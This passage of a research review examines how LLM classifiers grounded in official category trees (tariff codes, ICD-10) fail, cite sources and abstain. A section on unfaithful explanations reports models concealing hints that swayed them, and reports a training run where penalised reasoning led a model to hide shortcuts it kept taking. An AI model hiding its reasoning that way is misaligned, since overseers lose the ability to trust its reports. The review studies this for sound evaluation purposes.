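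The system's first choice matched the six-digit reference code for 64.2% of the products in the benchmark, and at least one of its top three choices matched for 78.3%. Having the notes in the prompt was often not enough for the system to rank the right heading first. In 102 of the 158 cases where its first choice of heading was wrong, the right heading was still a candidate after the fourth stage.

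Some of these apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark's reference codes, which give 3926.90 for the phone film. Zhang and colleagues therefore audited all 226 products where the system's six-digit code differed from the benchmark's. A language model that was not part of the system first compared both codes with the official rules, and a customs expert then confirmed or overruled the result.

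| Expert's verdict | Products |
|---|---|
| The rules favour the system's code | 96 |
| The rules favour the reference code | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The description or the reference code is faulty | 13 |

If the expert is right, at least 96 of the 632 reference codes (15%) are wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate a corrected accuracy of about 85.8% if the 96 and the 13 are not counted as system errors. But the system matched 406 reference codes, so their own counts give (406 + 96 + 13) / 632, or 81.5%. Adding only the 96 gives 79.4%.

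The audit is good evidence that the benchmark contains wrong codes, but its figures are uncertain. Only one expert reviewed each case, and that expert saw the language model's opinion first, which may have influenced the verdict. The audit also left out the 406 products where the system's code matched the benchmark's, although both could be wrong about some of them. Zhang and colleagues call the audit preliminary.

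Because the audit left out the matches, it also could not find correct codes with bad reasons. Zhang and colleagues warn about this problem and compare it to one in legal research software. They cite a study in which Magesh and colleagues distinguished between a correct answer and one that the cited authority supports. Magesh and colleagues found that two commercial tools hallucinated on about 17% and 33% of queries despite retrieving real sources.

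Zhang and colleagues describe their system as interpretable by construction. A reviewer can inspect each stage, and a program can confirm that the quotes are real. But the final stage produces its quotes after the fourth stage has narrowed the headings to three, and no experiment tested whether the quoted rules had determined the choice. A simple test would be to repeat the fourth stage without the notes and count how many first choices change.

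Two of the confirmed errors show that a rule's influence on a decision is separate from its correctness. The system classified a plastic filament for 3D printers by its material, although a rule in the plastics chapter gives priority to its form. That rule apparently had too little influence. For an Arduino circuit board, the expert concluded that the system had applied an exclusion too broadly. If so, the exclusion did produce the wrong decision, and a faithful explanation of the error would help the engineers find the clause to fix.

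### What models leave out of their reasons

Research on unfaithful explanations mostly uses hints. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint. According to Young, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models followed such hints without mentioning them and instead wrote plausible arguments for the suggested answer.

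Those models were not specially trained to reason, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested two that were. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not a sign that it is honest.

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open models, with 498 multiple-choice questions. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the type of hint, and was 53.9% across all the models for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. These rates depend on the scoring method. In related work on 10,276 of the cases, Young found that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

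Models that reason before answering produce a reasoning text and an answer that the user sees. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the two texts differed in faithfulness in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had misled a model. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figure was 92.5%, probably because it usually mentioned the hint only in its reasoning. A hospital that saves only the code and a short justification may therefore be discarding the reasoning, which is the more informative text.

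A classifier's prompt can contain many hints, such as a colleague's draft code, the order of the candidates, or the codes of similar patients. RAG-Coding, for example, could copy a code from one of the two worked examples in its prompt and then find a supporting quote in the new record. Hints in real coding are usually helpful, unlike those in most experiments. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles and found that it mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If classifiers behave similarly, they will rarely mention a correct draft code that they followed.

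Developers might try to solve this by training the model to write better reasons, but that can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model began to discuss shortcuts less, but it did not take fewer of them. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

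Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that penalising the reasoning made the model stop discussing them in the first run. In the same way, a classifier penalised for writing "I am guessing the subtype" may learn to leave out the sentence and keep guessing.

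A reason can also mislead by leaving out facts about the patient. If a record mentions fever, cough, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, a model could diagnose flu and truthfully cite the fever and cough while ignoring the signs of meningitis. *Discourse Structure as an Interpretable Signal for Detecting Hallucinated Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (preprint, June 2026) proposes to detect such reasoning from its structure. It hypothesizes that hallucinated diagnoses give weak clues a central place and play down contradictory ones. The evidence for this is weak because the data are synthetic and the benchmark's design made the good and bad explanations differ in structure, so a detector may only be picking up that built-in difference.

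### Do citations point to the text that the model used?

Studies of question answering come closer to a classifier that cites a node. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite sources. They added a few words from one of its answers to a document that did not support the answer, then ran the question again. A model that cites what it uses should ignore the added words, since the original source is normally still available.

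Wallat and colleagues added the words of the model's answer to a relevant document that the model had not cited. The model then cited that document in 57% of the cases they could score, compared with 12% for documents on random subjects. They conclude that the model often matches words to find a citation for an answer it already has.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a control that Wallat and colleagues had not used. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

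| Questions | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% |

The control ran the same questions without the added words. In one version of the experiment, Khan and Bhuyan altered a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited it again somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them. The high rate came entirely from the choice of passages, so it is not evidence of massive post-rationalisation.

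Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the results in the table can be interpreted another way. Once the words are in the passage, a model that cites the passage is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

Training the model to answer correctly did not improve its citations. Three search agents built from the same Qwen model, with rewards mainly for correct answers, moved their citations about as often as the original. One of them, R-Search, was slightly worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for their own. Still, there is no reason to expect that fine-tuning a classifier on correct labels will by itself make its reasons truthful. Khan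 and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows the added words. This would target the model's behaviour when the sources change, rather than what it reports.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides to cite. They gave the model the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how this affected its tendency to start a citation. The decision relied heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important factors. They conclude that the model can decide to cite in a process parallel to producing the answer. They tested only one small model, mostly on simple questions with one-sentence documents,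 so larger models may work differently.

Word matching could be a particular problem in a tree, because neighbouring nodes share much of their wording. A model that cites by matching names could cite the entry for the common cold to support a diagnosis of allergic rhinitis, even though that entry names allergic rhinitis only to exclude it. How often this happens is unknown, and the difference between 14.8% and 2.9% in the table shows that a rate from one kind of text may not apply to another.

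### How to test whether a cited node mattered

To find out whether a classifier's decisions depend on the nodes it cites, a developer can change those nodes and count how often the label changes. There are three useful changes:

- **Delete** the text of the cited node. If the text produced the decision, the label should sometimes change.
- **Reword** the text without changing its meaning. The label should stay the same.
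- **Swap** the text with that of a sibling. The label should follow the text.

In the rhinitis example, a swap would put the rule for unspecified rhinitis under J00. A classifier that reads the rule should then answer J00.

The code itself must stay on the list of permitted labels. If the developer deletes the whole node, a system that accepts only codes in the tree must choose another code, so the label changes even if the model never read the node's text. The candidates must also stay the same, because changing the index could change the search results. Each run should start a new conversation because, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains, the model's earlier answer can bias the next one.

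Some labels will change for no good reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can be enough, and warns against drawing conclusions from a single run. The developer therefore needs two controls, one with no change and one that deletes the text of a node the model did not cite. The effect of the cited text is then:

effect = share of labels that change when the cited text is gone − share that change when uncited text is gone

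The following results are invented, for 200 decisions.

| Change | Labels that change |
|---|---|
| None | 6 (3%) |
| Delete the text of an uncited node | 10 (5%) |
| Delete the text of the cited node | 40 (20%) |
| Reword the cited node | 12 (6%) |
| Swap the text of the cited node and a sibling | 110 (55%), including 100 that follow the text |

Deleting the cited text has an effect of 20% − 5% = 15 percentage points. The other 85% of the reasons could still be faithful because, as Wallat and colleagues note, a model that loses a source may reach the same answer from memory or from other evidence. Deletion therefore tends to understate how much a model uses the tree, especially for common codes that it knows well.

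A swap avoids this problem because the text and the model's memory point to different labels. In the invented results, the label followed the text half the time. But a model that has memorised ICD-10 may reject a swapped rule that it recognises as wrong, even if it normally relies on the rules it reads. Testing the classifier on a company's private categories, or on rules newer than the model's training data, would make this less likely.

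The same approach works for evidence from the input. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the model names the words that determined its label. A program then replaces those words with a neutral marker and runs the model again. Replacing the words preserves the grammar better than deleting them. For the receptionist's form, a developer could hide the draft code in one run and the word "rhinitis" in another.

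No one appears to have published such a test on a classifier grounded in a tree. The closest work comes from political science, where researchers give a model a codebook, a flat list of categories with definitions. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes several checks that need no correct answers, such as reordering the categories to see whether the labels change. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) describes two stronger tests for classifying political events. One replaces the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and the other gives each definition a different category's name. Some of the definitions still mention the original names, which could confuse a model that relies on them.

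*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026) goes further by changing the definitions and the worked examples independently. It also compares the model with a program that copies the label of the most similar example. That comparison would suit RAG-Coding, whose prompt contains both official text and the codes of similar patients. Research on trees has so far addressed different questions. *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (2026), for instance, examines whether a tree separates its categories more clearly after a language model revises it, not whether the classifier's reasons are true.

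The codebook tests change definitions whether or not the model cited them. They can show that a model follows its instructions in general, but testing a stated reason requires comparing the effects of changing cited nodes and uncited ones. This is relatively easy in a system that descends a tree, because the developer can take one step from the log, show the model the same siblings with one description changed, and record its choice without repeating the rest of the search. Testing the five rows in the invented example would take 1,000 short prompts.

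## When does a tree mislead the model or go unused?

A classifier that works as its developers intended can still fail because of its tree. The input may not belong to any category in the tree, the tree may be wrong, the model may ignore its contents, or the choice of category may depend on a rule the model can read but not apply.

### Inputs that fit no category

Suppose an insurer uses a tree of claim types to sort 1,000 messages, but 100 of them are not about claims. The classifier cannot abstain, so it mislabels all 100. It is right on 90% of the other 900, which adds 90 errors for a total of 190. Its taxonomy hallucination rate is still zero because every label it assigned is in the tree.

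A test set of only genuine claims would show 90% accuracy, but the insurer gets 81%. Test sets often leave out inputs from outside the tree because researchers build them from records that already have a correct label. Leftover categories such as "not elsewhere classified" don't cover these inputs, since they are for unusual members of a branch.

The insurer could add a "none fits" label, but then it has to decide how sure the model should be before it assigns any other label. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that plain accuracy rewards guessing, because abstaining earns nothing and a guess may earn a point. It proposes a scoring rule with a confidence threshold t, which the prompt states openly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

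p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The table applies this rule to the insurer's classifier and to a version that abstains on the 100 stray messages.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score, always answering | Score, abstaining on stray messages |
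|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 620 | 720 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 240 | 540 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −900 | 0 |

The second version gets no credit for abstaining under plain accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9 it only breaks even, because it is right on exactly 90% of the messages it labels.

The costs of the task determine the threshold t. If a correct label saves the insurer $2 of a clerk's time and a wrong one costs $18 to fix, the penalty is 18/2 = 9 and t is 0.9.

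### Models do not reliably follow a stated threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put an equivalent rule in the prompt that rewards abstaining instead of penalizing errors. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

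Moon ran a similar test on 12 versions of four smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the rule in the prompt and a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold, so frequent abstention doesn't show that a classifier abstains on the right inputs.

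Moon got better results at a threshold of 0.5 by having a program, rather than the model, decide when to abstain. The model answered every question and then judged, in a separate prompt, whether its answer was correct. The program used labelled examples to convert that judgment into a probability, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. This method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models that could say "I abstain" answered 7% with 82% accuracy. Under the penalty rule, the program scored about 0.18 points per question and the models 0.05. At higher thresholds the advantage was small or uncertain.

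The conversion to a probability has to be fitted to the kind of input the program will receive. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75, which is worse than always abstaining. With one of the models, the program needed more than 100 labelled questions to beat always abstaining at that threshold, but 200 were enough. The customs program that shortened a code wherever the model's confidence dropped also used an external threshold and would need similar calibration for each new kind of goods.

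Training may eventually make models follow thresholds by themselves. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that gives fine control over the threshold without an external program. Moon's simpler fine-tuning was less successful. A model trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer over 90% of questions at 0.75, up from 1%.

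### Extra text can discourage abstention

Supplying part of a tree may make a model abstain less often, even if that part is irrelevant. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorts questions by whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer them. The models abstained less with retrieved text than without it. When the text was insufficient, every model still gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining, and Gemma 27B, the smallest, had particular trouble.

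A list of ten candidate codes could also make a model less likely to abstain, because at least one will usually look plausible. But GPT-4o often returned no code in the Brazilian primary care benchmark, even though it had candidates to choose from. A developer can measure the effect by adding test inputs that belong nowhere in the tree and comparing how often the model abstains with and without candidates.

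### When the tree is wrong or out of date

Suppose a hospital's tree still lists M54.5, the retired American code for low back pain. A model may have learned one of its replacements, M54.50, but constrained decoding blocks that code and forces the model to output an obsolete one. If the hospital then checks the model's output against the same tree, it will find no invalid codes.

A tree can also be incomplete. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, point out that systems grounded in a knowledge graph often assume that the graph contains everything needed to answer. In their example, a user asks for common uses of a microwave oven. A model without a graph wrongly lists charging electronic devices, while a model limited to the graph lists only reheating food, which is correct but leaves out other uses, such as defrosting.

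A label missing from the tree is more informative than a fact missing from a graph of facts, because the missing label is invalid. J01.5, for example, is invalid because ICD-10 does not contain it. But a word missing from a label's entry may still describe that label. A doctor who writes "antritis" means sinusitis even if the entry for sinusitis lacks that synonym, and a model that relies only on the entry may wrongly answer that nothing fits.

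When the tree contradicts what a model remembers, the model can make two mistakes. It can follow a false entry or reject a true one. The cost of each depends on the quality of the tree. Take an invented case of 1,000 decisions in which the tree and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right:

| Model | Rejects true entries | Follows false entries | Right answers if the tree is right 950 times | Right answers if the tree is right 500 times |
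|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 20% | 60% | 780 | 600 |
| Trusting | 10% | 90% | 860 | 500 |

The trusting model is the better choice for a well-kept official tree, even though it accepts nearly every false entry. The sceptical model is better for a neglected private tree.

Which mistake a model makes may depend on how well it has learned the subject. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, examined attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. In cases where the input contradicted something the model had learned well, the model spread its attention over names in general, gave little to the words stating the correct fact, and answered from memory. In cases where the model lacked the knowledge, it concentrated on the wrong words in a misleading text and accepted them. These are individual cases and do not show how often each failure occurs. If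 the pattern holds for trees, models will tend to ignore a revised rule for a common code, which they have learned well, and to accept a faulty entry for a rare one.

Abstaining would be the safe response to a false entry, but a model may not be able to recognise one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the correct answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one. The small models in the study were supposed to detect the problem and abstain, but instructions to abstain did not protect them. Some versions of the test also ran the model without any passages for comparison. A developer could similarly run a classifier with and without the tree and send disagreements to a person. This would catch a false entry only where the model's memory is good enough to contradict it.

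Stronger models may be better at following new rules. Of the five models Gan and colleagues tested with the 2025 coding guidelines, only GPT-5 kept its score on the updated labels. But those guidelines were correct, so the result does not show whether GPT-5 would also follow false ones.

### When the model has the right facts and ignores them

A program has to write out part of a tree or graph as text before a language model can read it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, studied what happens inside a model that gives a wrong answer although the text contains the right one. They gave Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, 5,000 questions about films, each with up to 20 facts from a knowledge graph, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". They then calculated two scores for each answer:

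- The attention score is the share of attention on the facts that directly link the question to the correct answer, minus the share on all the other facts. It ranges from −1 to 1.
- The grounding score compares the model's internal representation of its answer with its representations of the relevant facts, and takes the cosine similarity of the closest match.

Li and colleagues expected wrong answers to have high attention scores, a sign that the model took a shortcut, and low grounding scores, a sign that it relied on memory. They split the answers at the median of each score and repeated the analysis on questions that required two linked facts and questions about tables. The figures are percentages of wrong answers.

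| Attention score | Grounding score | One fact | Two linked facts | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0 | 14.8 | 80.9 |
| High | High | 9.5 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| High | Low | 10.9 | 54.4 | 85.9 |
| Low | Low | 22.2 | 18.4 | 87.5 |

Answers with a low attention score and a high grounding score were the most reliable in all three tests. The results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that poor grounding is a more consistent sign of error than a high attention score. On questions with two linked facts, answers with high scores on both measures were wrong twice as often as answers with low scores on both. On tables, the model was wrong more than 80% of the time whatever the scores were.

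Each score is also a weak predictor on its own. On the one-fact questions, the absolute correlation with whether an answer was correct was 0.15 for grounding and 0.05 for attention. A high attention score is not obviously a fault, because the answer to a one-fact question depends on the linking fact. The study observed these patterns without altering the model's internal state, so it does not show that poor grounding causes the errors.

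Li and colleagues then trained a program to detect wrong answers from the two scores. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. The best of six alternatives reached 0.69 and 0.50, and 0.50 is no better than guessing. But the scores depend on the linking facts, which Li and colleagues found by tracing a path to the known correct answer. A classifier in use doesn't have that answer, so a developer could not apply the detector in this form.

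### Detecting wrong picks from a graph

In the main test in *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), Llama-4-Scout received a question and the part of a knowledge graph that a search had retrieved for it. The model could only pick nodes from that part or answer "unknown", so every node it picked was in the graph. Yet 49% of its picks were wrong on one set of questions, and 72% on each of two harder sets. For some of these errors, the search had not retrieved the right node, so the model's mistake was failing to answer "unknown" rather than ignoring evidence it had been given.

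KG-Guard is a small neural network that checks the picks in four steps:

1. It converts the text of every node and link into a vector.
2. It marks the nodes that the question mentions and the nodes that the model picked.
3. It adds a node for the question itself, links it to the nodes that the question mentions, and passes information between neighbouring nodes.
4. It classifies each picked node as right or wrong.

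The table gives F1 for finding wrong picks. It also gives the F1 for flagging every pick, because that useless strategy scores high when most picks are wrong.

| Questions | Picks that were wrong | Flag every pick | GPT-5-mini as judge | KG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP (real searches) | 49% | 65.9 | 59.2 | 82.0 |
| CWQ (complex questions) | 72% | 83.5 | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| PUGG (Polish) | 72% | 83.5 | 82.6 | 84.3 |

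KG-Guard clearly beat the alternatives in the table on the first set, but on the Polish set its F1 score was less than one point higher than that of flagging everything. F1 understates its value there, because KG-Guard can rank picks by how suspicious they are and flagging everything cannot. GPT-5-mini, which is over a year old, flagged picks cautiously. On the first set, 85% of the picks it flagged were wrong, but it found only 45% of the wrong ones. Llama-4-Scout did worse than random guessing on that set when it judged its own picks.

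Sawczyn and colleagues also sent the flagged picks back to Llama-4-Scout, which could revise its answer up to five times. The share of questions with a completely correct answer rose by about 17 percentage points on each set (from 42.8% to 60.4% on the first), and most of the gain came from the first revision. Part of the gain may have come from having another attempt, regardless of which picks were flagged. Revision also can't recover a node that the search missed.

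A developer would have to train a new detector for each combination of model and search method, using picks marked right or wrong. The method might also work less well on a tree than on a graph. A graph can connect the question to right and wrong answers in different ways, but every leaf in a tree has the same kind of path to the root.

### When the choice depends on rules

Search by similarity relies on the right label resembling the input, but official rules can override resemblance. One tariff heading, for example, excludes any article that belongs in heading 8539, which covers electric lamps. Even when a product closely matches the first heading's description, a model must therefore check whether it belongs in heading 8539, in a different part of the tree.

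Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *HSCODECOMP*, tested how well AI agents apply such rules to 632 products, many with untidy descriptions, from a large online shopping platform. Two experts assigned each product a ten-digit tariff code, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The best agent, which used GPT-5 with web search and product photos, got 46.8% of the codes right, compared with 95.0% for human experts.

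| Digits right | GPT-5 without tools | GPT-5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 (chapter) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| First 4 (heading) | 70.9% | 72.1% |
| First 6 (subheading) | 60.0% | 62.4% |
| First 8 | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| All 10 | 29.3% | 46.8% |

The tools for accessing the tree made almost no difference to the first six digits, which depend most on interpreting the international rules. They helped with the national digits, which a model can look up once it has found the right subheading. Given the right first six digits, the agent completed the code correctly 75% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5 alone.

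Yang and colleagues then gave three agents the written principles that experts use to apply the tariff. The best agent's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.8%, another's rose from 41.3% to 43.0%, and the third's did not change. The largest of these differences is 19 products, so the principles had no clear effect. Product photos helped the best agent more, raising its accuracy from 42.7% to 46.8%, because they can show a material or surface that the description omits and that no improvement to the tree could supply.

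Agents built on GPT-5's several successors may do better. The customs system that Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues described in May 2026 was apparently tested on the same 632 products. It got the first six digits right for 64.2% of them, only slightly more than the best agent of 2025, although it had the official notes in its prompt and followed a fixed procedure.

Mistakes in the reference codes may explain part of the gap between agents and people. When Yang and colleagues had another expert relabel a tenth of the products, that expert disagreed with 2% of the codes. But the preliminary audit of the May 2026 system's mismatches put the share of wrong reference codes at 15% or more. The experts in the original study may have had the same habits, which would have hidden some errors. The auditor also thought professionals could reasonably disagree on 83 products. The categories for these products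 may overlap, in which case there may be no single correct code.

### Fixing one kind of error can worsen another

PRISM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has 9,448 test items in 65 tasks and separates errors by cause. A model may remember something false, lack knowledge it needs, reason badly, or break the user's instructions. They compared several versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see how common remedies affect each kind of error. The original model had one worked example in its prompt. The figures are error rates in percent.

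| Kind of error | Original model | With three examples | Trained to follow instructions | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memory | 43.2 | 43.0 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Broken instructions | 35.3 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

Training on reasoning reduced mathematical errors by 6 percentage points but increased the other three kinds of error by 18 to 27 points. Training to follow instructions reduced false memories the most and had almost no effect on mathematical errors. Extra examples had very little effect.

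The damage from the reasoning training is probably an extreme case, since the model was small and the training data was a narrow set of school mathematics problems. Models can improve without trading one ability for another. For example, GPT-5.2 had lower error rates than GPT-5.1 in all four categories.

Grounded classifiers show trade-offs similar to those in Wu and colleagues' study, which did not test retrieval or trees. Kim and colleagues' trie eliminated invalid customs codes but made models without fine-tuning less accurate on average. RAG-Coding's guideline check removed wrong codes but added over-specified ones. A developer who counted only invalid codes in the first case, or only deletions in the second, would have seen an improvement and missed the new errors.

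## How should the tree be built and kept current?

The methods so far judge a model's output against the tree, so they can't correct mistakes in the tree. A developer can adopt an official tree, have a language model revise one, or have a language model build one from past cases.

| Source | What it costs | Who can check it | Errors it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official tree | Loading each new edition and adding guidance that the published text omits | Anyone with the published edition | Unwritten conventions, overlapping categories, retired codes |
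| Official tree revised by a language model | A few long prompts, then expert review of the changes | A program can confirm that every old label has a place, but only an expert can judge a new name or parent | Names that change a category's meaning, misplaced or merged categories |
| Tree learned from cases | Solved cases, many model runs and a test of each new node | Experts in the field, or a program if it can test the answers | Invented, misplaced and duplicate nodes, and gaps where there were no cases |

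### What official text leaves out

An official tree is the easiest to check, and other organisations accept its codes, but its authors may apply unwritten rules. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a political-science codebook for sorting statements about European summits into categories such as credit-claiming and blame-shifting. The original coders, who had trained together, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Independent coders, who like a language model had only the published text, reached about 0.43.

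Tai and Li propose an audit to determine whether an error comes from the model or from the text. The developer runs the model on labelled documents, finds the categories it confuses most, and reads five to ten documents for each pattern of confusion. Each error then has one of four causes:

- The text is clear and the model misapplied it.
- The reference label is wrong or inconsistent.
- The text is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory.
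- The right answer depends on a rule that nobody has decided yet.

Only the third cause justifies rewriting an entry, and only if the same faulty clause explains the errors in most of the documents reviewed. Tai and Li tried this with Llama 3.3 70B on the summit codebook and on one for political violence in Pakistan. In both cases, the rewritten entries reduced the targeted errors in new documents. "Other" had the lowest F1 of the 12 violence categories, at 0.40, which suggests that leftover categories need explicit conditions too. A hospital can't rewrite ICD-10, but it can add its own notes to the official entries.

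### Having a language model revise the tree

Official and commercial trees can also be confusing, for example when a category named "Design" appears under both "Web" and "Fashion". In January 2026, *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* tested whether older Claude models could improve three such trees, for Amazon products (584 categories), books (152) and scientific fields (152).

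The model reads the whole tree in one prompt and returns a new path for each old one. It may rename a category, move it, merge it with another or insert a level above it, but it may not add leaves. A program discards any changes to paths that it can't match to the original tree.

The models revised the trees extensively. Claude 3 Sonnet renamed about 397 nodes in the product tree. In the science tree, which has 145 categories at its lower level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved 138 nodes and inserted 82 intermediate ones. The models rarely merged nodes, doing so for no more than about 14 in any tree. Haiku, the smallest model, also proposed revisions to an average of 21 paths that did not exist in the science tree. The program could catch these by comparing them with the original tree.

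The researchers then trained DistilBERT as a classifier on each tree. DistilBERT is a small embedding model, not a generative language model, and it scores how well a text's vector matches each label's vector. They represented the labels in four ways, two of which removed the meaning of the names as a control. The table gives macro-F1.

| Tree | Form of the label | Products | Books | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
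| Original | No text, only an output number | 0.142 | 0.348 | 0.720 |
| Original | Code for its position, such as 1.10.20 | 0.351 | 0.508 | 0.767 |
| Original | Full path | 0.432 | 0.582 | 0.783 |
| Original | Own name | 0.457 | 0.583 | 0.785 |
| Revised by Haiku | Own name | 0.475 | 0.610 | 0.786 |
| Revised by Claude 3 Sonnet | Own name | 0.462 | 0.609 | 0.791 |
| Revised by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Own name | 0.460 | 0.612 | 0.802 |

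The best revision of the names raised macro-F1 by 1.8 percentage points for products, 2.9 for books and 1.7 for science. All nine combinations of model and dataset improved, though one by only 0.1 points. Having meaningful names at all mattered more, since replacing them with position codes lowered macro-F1 by an average of 6.6 points.

Full paths did slightly worse than names alone, but Yoshimura and Kashima found that paths helped GPT-4o mini considerably with product reviews. A trained classifier can learn from examples which "Design" a label refers to, while a model with only a prompt has to infer this from the text. So the best label wording for an embedding model may not be the best for an LLM classifier.

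Nobody checked whether the edits were correct, so a higher F1 may mean only that the new names suited DistilBERT. Moving official codes also causes problems for hospitals, which still have to report the original ones. A program can convert a renamed or moved label back, but not a merged one, which has more than one original. A cautious developer could keep the official codes and structure and use the model's clearer names only in prompts.

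### Learning a tree from solved cases

Where no official tree exists, a model can build one from experience. *Learning to Debug* (Bai and Ren, 2025) describes GROVE, an NVIDIA system that learns from solved faults in hardware designs. Each design has to obey rules called assertions, such as that a request must receive a response within two clock cycles. When a design breaks one, the model has to find the faulty code and fix it, so its task involves more than labelling.

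GROVE builds its tree as follows:

1. A language model compares a faulty design with the known fix. It writes a general lesson, states when the lesson applies, and proposes a place for it in the tree.
2. The program adds that one lesson to a prompt and has the model try the same case again. A verification tool checks whether the repaired design obeys its assertions.
3. If the success rate has not fallen, the program adds the lesson to the tree, provided that it has conditions of use and is exactly one level below its parent.

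For example, one design stored a 10-bit input in a 9-bit register. The lesson was to match the register's width to its input, and the condition was a register narrower than the specification requires.

The program also limits the tree to 216 nodes at the top level and 144 children per node. If an edit would exceed a limit, the model has to propose a different one. The top-level limit ensures that every main branch fits into an overview of at most 80,000 tokens. The model starts from this overview and opens branches over up to ten rounds. The depth is configurable, and the finished tree had six levels, with most lessons on the second and third. Learning from 732 cases took less than 24 hours with eight parallel processes.

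The test in step 2 is weak because a lesson only has to do no harm in the case it came from. A false lesson can therefore pass if the model ignores it. Bai and Ren chose this test to limit costs and to avoid discarding lessons that might be useful elsewhere. They leave testing on other cases to future work.

The next table gives the percentage of about 183 new cases that each system repaired on the first attempt.

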